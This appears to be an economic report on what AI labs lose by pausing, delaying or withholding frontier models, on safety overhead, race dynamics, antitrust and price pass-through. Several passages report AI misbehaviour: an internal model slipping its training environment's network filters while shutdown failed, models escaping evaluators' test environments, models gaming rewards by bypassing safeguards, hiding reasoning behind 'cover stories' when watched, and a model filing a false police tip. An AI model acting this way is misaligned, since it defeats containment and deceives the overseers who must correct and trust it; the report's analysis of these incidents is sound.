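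Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different objection to Amodei's earlier essay, asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. The later proposal partly answers this objection because it calls for legislation. But Anthropic would still benefit if Congress based the law on Anthropic's existing practices, since its competitors would have more to change.

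The labs' record also gives some reason for suspicion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year and supported it only after the governor signed it, according to 張. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of the same four companies would not promise to release only models that had passed independent safety tests.

OpenAI has called for technical standards, which specify things like how to test a model for hacking skills and what result is acceptable. Two labs can both comply with the state laws while using tests that outsiders can't compare. A common standard would fix that and help labs plan their spending, because they would know in advance what they had to pass.

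Standards can take a long time to write, and late ones helped delay the EU's high-risk rules by 16 months. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A standard for testing chatbots, for instance, would have been of limited use for agents that work unsupervised for hours. Karpf's question about self-regulation applies here because the people who know most about testing frontier models often work for the labs. If they write the standards, they may choose tests that their labs' models already pass.

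## What does a lab lose when it delays or withholds a model?

A short delay probably costs a frontier lab much less than its computing bill for the same weeks, because the lab can use most of its chips for other work. The greater danger is losing customers to a competitor that didn't wait. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model may cost the company $0.8 billion to $2 billion, not counting lost customers, though this estimate depends on guesses about how it uses the spare chips.

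### The parts of the cost

A rough formula is:

Cost of delay = cost of the chips set aside − value of the work they do instead + profit forgone on new models + profit from customers who leave − cost of incidents avoided − value of lessons learned

If a lab delays a model before training it, the lab still pays for the chips it had planned to use, and it will need chips again when the training runs. If the lab has already trained the model, it mostly loses profit. Few chips sit idle, because those that would have served the new model can serve the old one.

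A lab that delays a new model loses only the extra profit it would have brought in, since the old model stays on sale. Suppose the new model would earn $100 million a week more than the old one for 26 weeks, until a competitor overtakes it. If the lab is six weeks late and the competitor is on time, the lab permanently loses $600 million. If the competitor is also six weeks late, the lab still earns the full $2.6 billion, but six weeks later. At 10% annual interest, that wait costs about $30 million, a twentieth of what the lab loses by delaying alone.

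Postponed research can make later models late as well, and the lab then loses some of their profit too.

The savings from a pause are even harder to estimate. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That is small next to the cost of a pause, but a lab may also face lawsuits, lost customers or a government order after a serious accident. If a pause removed a 5% chance of a $10 billion loss, it would be worth $500 million to the lab, even ignoring harm to others.

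### What stopped in 2026, and what continued

| Lab and date | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed August 18 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products |
| OpenAI, announced September 25, ended October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools inside the company | ChatGPT and the API |
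| OpenAI, from September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of earlier models |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sale of existing models |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research, for 14 days | Other uses of the model, and research with older ones |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | General release of new frontier models, until it improves its misuse filters | Sale of existing models |

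OpenAI's first pause was initially broader than the table suggests. Right after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided case by case what could restart, and gave safety research priority access to its more secure systems. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

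Another reason for the pause was that Astra, then unreleased, seemed to have dangerous hacking skills. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that these skills might be "critical", the level at which its policy required a pause. Five weeks later, Astra was on sale and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it needed the computing capacity for existing subscribers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The August pause therefore can't have kept Astra off the market for long.

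The second pause began after an internal research model found a gap in the network filters around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one, so it also lost the computing already used.

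OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. It had announced the pause six days earlier. ChatGPT and the API were unaffected, the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Six days of OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 is about $820 million, but much of that paid for serving customers. If the paused work normally used a fifth of the computing, its share was about $160 million. Some of the chips it used could have served the subscribers OpenAI turned away earlier in September, though it is unclear whether OpenAI reassigned them.

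The pause also gave OpenAI time to learn from a fairly harmless escape. It now has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The consequences would have been much worse if the company had first discovered the faulty shutdown during something like the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent in completing tasks, which customers might like, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. By late November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which Parekh lists at $40 per million output tokens, so customers waited no more than about two months for a newer Astra.

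Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. A lab that expects pauses can prepare other jobs for its chips, which should make each pause cheaper.

Anthropic was slower to pause than OpenAI. In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its models had also escaped from test environments run by outside evaluators. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training. At $500,000 each, those engineers cost $75 million a year. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so it lost the product work they would have done.

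Anthropic's larger delay affects pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Amodei says the company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

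Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic loses by pausing pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had already finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. If so, it would lose almost nothing by pausing. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

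### The six weeks in dollars

Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion for computing in the twelve months to September 2027, or about $8.1 billion in an average six weeks. Idle capacity under these contracts could cost that much only if Anthropic used none of the chips, even to serve customers or run smaller experiments. The payments probably also start below the average, because Anthropic is still adding capacity. At the third-quarter rate, it would spend about $4.6 billion on all its computing in six weeks.

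Anthropic owes the $8.1 billion whether or not it pretrains a model in those weeks, so that figure doesn't measure the loss from a delay. The loss from not using the chips for pretraining depends on what they do instead, and the total loss could exceed $8.1 billion if the delay drove away enough customers.

To estimate the loss, suppose pretraining would have used a quarter of the committed capacity, worth $2 billion over six weeks. That is a larger share than Denain and Wu found for final training runs, but their averages include weeks without a large run. Suppose also that the delay makes the next model six weeks late, and that this model would have earned $100 million a week more than the current one, or about 8% of Anthropic's weekly revenue in the third quarter.

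The table compares two assumptions, that Anthropic reuses 90% of the chips for work of equal value and that it reuses only 30%.

| | 90% reused | 30% reused |
|---|---|---|
| Chips set aside for pretraining | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Value of their other work | −$1.8 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Profit forgone on the next model | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| **Loss before counting lost customers** | **$0.8 billion** | **$2.0 billion** |

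The first assumption seems closer to the truth. In the third quarter, Anthropic was renting about $2.3 billion of short-term capacity every six weeks. It could move some of that work to the spare chips and rent less. But some rental contracts may last longer than the delay, and a cluster set up for one huge training run may take time to convert.

Anthropic could even earn more from the spare chips than they cost by using them to serve customers, but the extra customers would have to pay well. Parekh cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 subscription can buy up to about $2,500 of use at API prices, so a heavy subscriber may pay as little as 8 cents for use that would cost an API customer a dollar.

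Losing customers could cost more than any of this. If customers who supply 1% of Anthropic's revenue left for a year, the company would lose about $680 million in revenue, or $580 million after serving costs, given its 85% gross margin. Losing 4% would cost $2.3 billion after serving costs, more than the whole loss in the second column. Losing a few large contracts could have that effect, since Anthropic depends heavily on its two biggest customers.

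### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because US frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its closest competitor by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half that lead.

By contrast, economic and technical modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

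Both can be right because Amodei is concerned with when Anthropic has its next model, while Lifland is estimating when AI reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic's research continues while the large training run is on hold, so researchers can test better training methods on small models and use them when the run starts. They would then recover all but two or three of the 42 lost days. But a customer choosing a coding assistant compares the models on sale that day, so Anthropic could still lose the contract to a competitor that released its model six weeks earlier.

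Delaying pretraining looks like an inefficient way to slow AI down, because Anthropic could bear most of the commercial cost of a six-week delay while slowing worldwide progress by only a few days. But the company's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and it gets the full six weeks for that work.

The 14-day wait may slow progress more. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These are medians of wide ranges. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so he may be inclined to find a six-week delay too small, and Amodei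 may be inclined to describe his own company's sacrifice as large.

The wait sets a lab back more as models get better at research. If a new model makes research 10% faster, a lab that waits 14 days to use it loses 1.4 days of progress at the old speed. If the model doubles the speed, the lab loses 14 days of progress. This loss recurs with each new model, unlike a single delay to pretraining. The direct cost in sales is small because the rule still allows the lab to sell the model during those two weeks.

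### Keeping the strongest models inside

A lab could also decide never to sell its best models. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models are safe to release. According to Parekh's summary of the report, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some employees think the problems can be fixed, while others want to keep future frontier models for internal use only or stop training them.

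They worry partly about reinforcement learning, because stronger models are better at earning rewards by cheating, including by bypassing their own safeguards. The models also seem to detect when people are watching. According to Axios' sources, some hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people who read it. If so, passing a pre-release test is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

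OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it may hold models back even when doing so costs it money, but that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe. OpenAI's September escape supports that last point, because it involved an internal model. A lab that keeps its best models internal gives up the revenue from selling them but still bears some of the risk of an expensive accident.

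Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue by delaying or withholding a model, because it earns most of its money from recent models. After six months without a release, it would still keep some of that revenue, since many customers would continue using the older models. But if revenue fell by 3% a month, its annual rate would drop from $68 billion to $47 billion in a year, while its committed payments stayed the same. The lab would also keep paying to train and run models that brought in no sales.

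The decline would be much slower if every US frontier lab withheld its best models, because customers would have fewer alternatives. Even then, Chinese developers could match the models on sale within 6 to 12 months, based on Amodei's estimate of the US lead.

A lab could withhold a model from the public and still recover some of the revenue. It could sell the model only to organisations it has authorised, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. It could also use the model internally to train a smaller, less dangerous one for everyone else, or to make discoveries that it can sell. The smaller model might inherit the larger model's faults, so the lab would have to test for them.

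## How much added safety cost could a lab carry, and would competition let it?

Anthropic could spend about a quarter more on computing, all of it for safety, before its adjusted operating profit disappeared. OpenAI has no profit, so its investors would have to pay, while Google could draw on its advertising profits. But a lab that can afford a safety measure may still decide against it, because it could lose customers to competitors that don't spend the money.

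### What each lab could afford

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.46 billion. It spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra's profile of the company. Safety measures that added 5% to that spending would cost $493 million, a fifth of the profit. Measures that added 25% would cost $2.47 billion, all of the profit.

| | Computing per quarter | Operating result now | With 5% more computing | With 25% more computing |
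|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, adjusted | $9.9 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.0 billion | About zero |
| OpenAI, adjusted | $12.5 billion | −$10.9 billion | −$11.5 billion | −$14.0 billion |
| Invented lab, with its parent company's profit | $10 billion | $30 billion | $29.5 billion | $27.5 billion |

In OpenAI's row, its $50 billion of computing for 2026 is spread evenly over the year. At its current rate of losses, each $100 billion it raises would last a little over nine quarters, or about seven with a 25% safety overhead. The hypothetical parent company would lose at most 8% of its profit.

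A 25% overhead on all computing would be a very expensive safety programme. Serving customers took about 27% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of the year. If Anthropic ran the 2025 filters, with their 23.7% overhead, on every customer request and monitored half of its other computing at the 20% overhead OpenAI reported, the total overhead would be about 14%. That would cost just over half of the adjusted profit. With newer filters that add 1%, the total would be less than 8% and would cost about 30% of the profit.

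However, extra chips may cost more than the average chip. If Anthropic had to rent them at short notice, for 50% more than under long contracts, 5% more computing would cost about $615 million instead of $493 million.

Anthropic could also pay for safety out of its reserves, which were about $228 billion after the share sale. A 25% overhead on its computing bill would cost about $10 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and about $29 billion a year once the larger committed payments begin after September 2027.

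Some safety measures reduce revenue instead of adding to computing costs. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Removing them all in the third quarter would have reduced revenue by $850 million to $1.2 billion. After subtracting the cost of serving them, Anthropic would have lost 29% to 41% of its adjusted profit for the quarter, much more than it would have lost from a 5% computing overhead. Many of these customers may have broken commercial rules that have little to do with safety, so a safety law would probably not require Anthropic to remove all of them.

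### When one lab pays and its rival doesn't

Suppose two labs would each make $2.5 billion a quarter, and a safeguard costs $0.5 billion. If only one lab adopts it, that lab also loses $1 billion of profit to its rival, whose model is faster and refuses fewer requests. For each lab without the safeguard, both labs lose an expected $0.4 billion each from accidents, because customers and lawmakers blame the whole industry.

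| | Rival adds the safeguard | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab adds the safeguard** | $2.0 billion | $0.6 billion |
| **Lab doesn't** | $3.1 billion | $1.7 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the lab makes more money without the safeguard. Both labs therefore leave it out and earn $1.7 billion each, although each would earn $2.0 billion if both added it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law requiring both labs to add the safeguard would leave each $0.3 billion better off.

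The result depends on which model customers prefer. If they preferred the safer one, and the $1 billion went to the lab with the safeguard, both labs would add the safeguard even if no law required it.

### Races to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build an extremely powerful AI, with the prize going to whoever finishes first. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

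In the model described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team that wins safely scores 1, and every team scores 0 if a disaster happens. If a rival wins safely, a team's score ranges from 1 if it has no enmity towards that rival to 0, the same as in a disaster, if it has the greatest enmity.

If the teams know each other's skill, the leader can be only as safe as its lead permits:

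Leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With the greatest enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any safer, the second team would be able and willing to overtake it by cutting its own safety. With half the enmity, the leader could double its safety level to 0.6.

The next table applies the model to two teams and to five, with enmity between them at its greatest. In the rows with a wide range of skill, skill has more influence on who wins, and cutting safety has less.

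| Teams | Range of skill | Risk if no team knows any team's skill | Risk if all skills are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 20% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. Information also increases the risk, a result the paper describes as surprising. If a team knows how far behind it is, it can work out how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader has to respond.

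The percentages don't apply to real labs, which sell a series of models and can survive losing a round. The theoretical model also leaves out customers who might prefer a safer product. But it suggests why a lab with a comfortable lead may be more careful than one in a close race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this.

In that experiment's game, two players who are always safe can expect to score 59 each. A player who is always unsafe against a safe opponent can expect 121.6 if there is no disaster. At a 40% risk of disaster, that player's expected score is still 73, so either player would gain by abandoning safety. Mutual safety becomes stable only when the risk reaches about 52%. If both players start out unsafe, neither gains by becoming safe alone until the risk passes 92%.

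*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds the time labs take to notice that a competitor has broken an agreement to go slowly. Suppose racing makes a lab's profits grow 50 percentage points a year faster if it races alone, but only 20 points faster if everyone races. If racing adds less than roughly a 20% yearly risk of catastrophe, labs that care only about profit can't sustain the agreement. Between roughly 20% and 50%, they can sustain it only if they discover cheating quickly enough. Above roughly 50%, they can sustain it however long discovery takes. In every case, all the labs racing is also a stable outcome.

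Those growth rates are invented, but the risks required to deter a profit-seeking lab from racing are worryingly high. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei puts the total probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A lab that shared that view but considered only its profits could still find racing more profitable.

The race models also help explain why Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every lab. Evaluators who can see a training run as it happens would discover cheating sooner. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's skill makes the race worse, so the evaluators would ideally confirm that a lab is keeping its promises without revealing how good its next model is.

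### What a lab gains by being safer

Amodei writes that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety in a "race to the top". The evidence that customers reward safety is mixed. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, demand for its Astra model exceeded its computing capacity, so those customers evidently cared more about the model's quality than about safety.

Business customers may be more cautious, since they have to answer to their own customers if something goes wrong. But no lab seems to have published how many sales it won because of safety. Mills reports that some buyers consider open-weight models safer, so even a buyer who cares about safety may not choose a frontier lab.

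Anthropic has also lost business over a safety restriction. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using those models. The Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is challenging in court. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute may lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

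The threat of lawsuits gives a lab a reason to prevent harm to other people, but only up to the amount it could pay. If an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the expected damage is $10 billion. But a lab worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

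Liability should work better for smaller accidents. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police said one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026. A company can easily pay for a mistake of that size, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a good reason to prevent another. The harder part may be proving who was at fault when a customer's software, a lab's model and a user's instructions all contributed.

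Insurers can charge careless labs more, but this would give labs only a small incentive to spend on safety. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, so lower premiums could reward labs only for preventing ordinary accidents. If $1 billion of cover cost 2% a year and good safety practices halved the price, a lab would save $10 million a year, while a 5% computing overhead for safety would cost Anthropic about $2 billion a year.

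Labs could lose staff over safety. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. This is weak evidence that they would leave over safety, because signing a statement is easy and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also signed. Resignations are stronger evidence. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* recounts that an Anthropic researcher quit in September, warning that frontier labs are "gambling with our lives". If a few such departures delayed a model by four weeks, they would cost Anthropic $400 million at the $100 million a week assumed earlier, which is not much less than a 5% overhead for one quarter.

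**Avoiding an incident.** An accident can lead to lawsuits and a government order, and the government can also act before any accident. The export controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June lasted 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If those models had supplied a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, 18 days of that revenue at the second-quarter rate would have been about $460 million, though many customers presumably switched to its other models.

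A much larger accident could justify a lot of safety spending on commercial grounds alone. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. To pay for itself, $2 billion a year of safety spending would have to cut a lab's yearly chance of losing $20 billion by 10 percentage points. If the accident would wipe out a lab worth $1.5 trillion, a cut of 0.13 points would be enough.

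This seems to be the strongest commercial argument for safety, but nobody can measure a change of 0.13 points. A manager who doubts the danger can easily assume the benefit is zero. The Hugging Face break-in probably didn't change many of these managers' minds, because the economic damage was minimal.

### Investors, open-weight models and foreign rivals

Investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 150 times its annualised adjusted profit, so they are paying mainly for profits they expect later. Suppose they expect it eventually to keep 30% of its revenue as profit. A permanent 5% computing overhead, which costs $2 billion a year, would reduce that to about 27% at the third-quarter ratio of computing to revenue. If the share price fell in proportion, the company would lose about $145 billion in value, though it might recover some of the cost by raising prices.

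Ordinary shareholders can't easily vote out Anthropic's managers, because its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. A falling share price would still hurt employees paid in shares and make it harder to raise money. Labs without such protections are more exposed to pressure from shareholders.

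Pressure to keep growing also comes from outside the labs. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years. About 40% of the US stock market depends on optimism about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A politician who supports a slowdown therefore risks being blamed if voters' savings lose value.

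*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that financial pressure from heavy spending may instead be the real reason labs want a slowdown. It is plausibly part of their motive. If every lab cut its research computing by a quarter, Anthropic would save almost $2 billion over six months without falling behind, based on its spending in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic cut alone, it would save the same amount but might lose its customers.

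Open-weight models limit how long a US lab can stay safer and slower without losing customers. Just Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. A developer can remove an open model's safety training cheaply. According to Sacra, customers who worry about sending data to China can buy access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 from US companies that run it entirely in the United States and keep none of the data.

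A law that applies to every US lab stops OpenAI and Anthropic from gaining an advantage over each other by skipping the required safety work, but it doesn't stop customers from moving to Chinese models such as Kimi. How much this matters depends on how burdensome the requirements are. A filter that adds 1% overhead is unlikely to drive many customers away, whereas a year's delay would give Chinese developers time to catch up.

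Some safety measures help labs against these competitors. Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Checking customers' identities makes it harder both to copy a model this way and to misuse it. Restricting a new model to trusted organisations can do the same.

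### What Anthropic says it would do alone

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules, not private companies acting alone.

Amodei's September essay sets out a three-step plan, but Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, access for outside evaluators. The other two steps are common standards and speed limits for labs in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination.

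The October prospectus divides the work in much the same way. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The essay and the prospectus differ more in emphasis. The essay says Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", while Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

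The essay and the prospectus also treat self-improving AI differently. The essay says that labs must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes it the core of the business plan and says Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company can hold both views if it thinks self-improvement is dangerous but expects competitors to go ahead anyway. A lab in the prisoner's dilemma is in this position, which gives investors little reason to expect restraint.

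Five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait without any agreement from competitors. This was more than it had promised in either document to do alone. But the delay was fairly cheap for a company with Anthropic's reserves, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept a cost that threatened its position.

### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

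Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a deal to limit output is a standard example, and that a joint pause could look like such a deal.

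Safety may not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so a pause that cost customers $1 billion could cost the labs $3 billion.

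The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. If each lab decides separately to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but nothing stops a competitor from continuing. A contract with inspections and penalties would make the pause more credible, but prosecutors could use it as strong evidence against the labs. The labs could instead each hire the same auditor to test their models and order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work.

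Fear of antitrust law also discourages more modest cooperation, such as the joint testing and information sharing considered in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, testified that its members have not even discussed how to counter the copying of their models. Labs can ask the government for advice on a specific plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months.

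### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would give labs limited protection from antitrust law. Companies could share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI.

The risks it covers include theft by hostile countries, help with making weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control or switch off. It also covers AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of these dangers substantially more likely.

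Before a joint delay, the companies must tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict. They don't need its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The government must keep the notice secret, so a startup waiting for a delayed model might never learn why the labs held it back.

If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill defines "exclusive purpose" as meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of their action had another purpose. The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop a delay if the companies can't prove both good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the delay is likely to increase the overall risk.

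The exclusive-purpose test could be hard to pass because a slowdown also saves money. If Anthropic and its competitors agreed to train fewer models, a plaintiff could argue that they did so to save the almost $2 billion calculated earlier. A short delay to fix a specific flaw would be easier to defend than a general limit on the speed of research. The bill also doesn't assign anyone to check that labs keep their agreement, so the labs would have to arrange this themselves.

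According to the sponsors' summary, price-fixing and dividing up a market would remain illegal, but the bill's explicit rule against them applies only to the part on sharing information. A delay meant to raise prices should still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but Congress could easily remove any doubt by applying the rule to both parts.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Just Security's article argues that the bill's safeguards make abuse very unlikely, but its authors helped develop the proposal. Google also supports the bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, which may attract lawmakers who would oppose a slowdown.

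Senators also tried to add a narrow AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026). The separate Schiff–Banks bill had received no recorded votes by late August.

Felstead would prefer a law that requires labs to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger. Obeying such a law isn't a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear, and every US lab would bear the cost at the same time. But Congress would have to set those levels, and Felstead thinks it is unlikely to act soon.

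## How do a lab's costs reach a startup through the price of its models?

A lab usually passes part of any increase in the cost of producing tokens on to its customers. If a safety measure adds 5% to a lab's computing costs, a startup that spends 40% of its revenue on models might lose about 1% of revenue, which is a fifth of its profit if its operating margin is 5%. But list prices and the number of tokens per task often change by much more.

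### How much of a cost do labs pass on?

Suppose a lab with no competitors could give away 100 units of tokens a day, and sells one unit fewer for every dollar it charges per unit. If each unit costs $20 to produce, the most profitable price is $60, at which the lab sells 40 units and makes a daily profit of $1,600. A filter that adds $10 to the cost of each unit raises the most profitable price to $65, so the lab passes on half of the added cost and its profit falls to $1,225. If it raised its price by the full $10, it would lose more sales and its profit would be only $1,200.

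The standard result is that a monopolist passes on half of an increase in its cost per unit, if that cost is the same at any level of output and demand is linear, meaning each extra dollar on the price loses the same number of sales. Ritz (2019), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, notes that in the textbook version of this model, the share passed on rises towards 100% as more sellers compete. The table applies that model to identical labs that each decide how much to produce.

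| Competing labs | Price rise per $1 of cost, if all labs pay it | Price rise per $1 of cost, if one lab pays it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| 3 | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| 5 | $0.83 | $0.17 |
| 20 | $0.95 | $0.05 |

A filter that the law requires every lab to run should therefore raise prices more than one that a single lab adds voluntarily. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the UK's competition regulator, found some real-world evidence for this difference but no clear evidence of its size. The requirement might not cover companies that host open-weight models, and if customers can switch to those companies, the labs will have to absorb more of the filter's cost.

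Fixed costs, by contrast, don't change a lab's most profitable price. If the lab in the first example has to spend $200 a day on testing and outside evaluators, its best price is still $60. It makes $1,400 at that price and would make $1,375 at $65. Security and the monitoring of a lab's own agents are also fixed costs, because they don't depend on how many tokens customers buy. Fixed costs can still reach customers later if they lead a lab to release fewer models or drive a competitor out of the market.

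The shortage of chips can limit how much of a cost increase labs pass on to startups. Ritz shows that pass-through falls when each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, and approaches zero when sellers can't produce any more. A lab that already sells every token it can make charges whatever customers will pay for that amount. A higher cost per token doesn't change the amount, so the price stays the same. When the cost of each extra unit rises steeply, competition can even reduce pass-through. Suppose demand is linear, a 1% price rise loses 2% of sales, and a 1% increase in output raises the cost of the next unit by 2%. By Ritz's formula, a monopolist passes on 25% of a small cost increase and a perfectly competitive industry only 20%.

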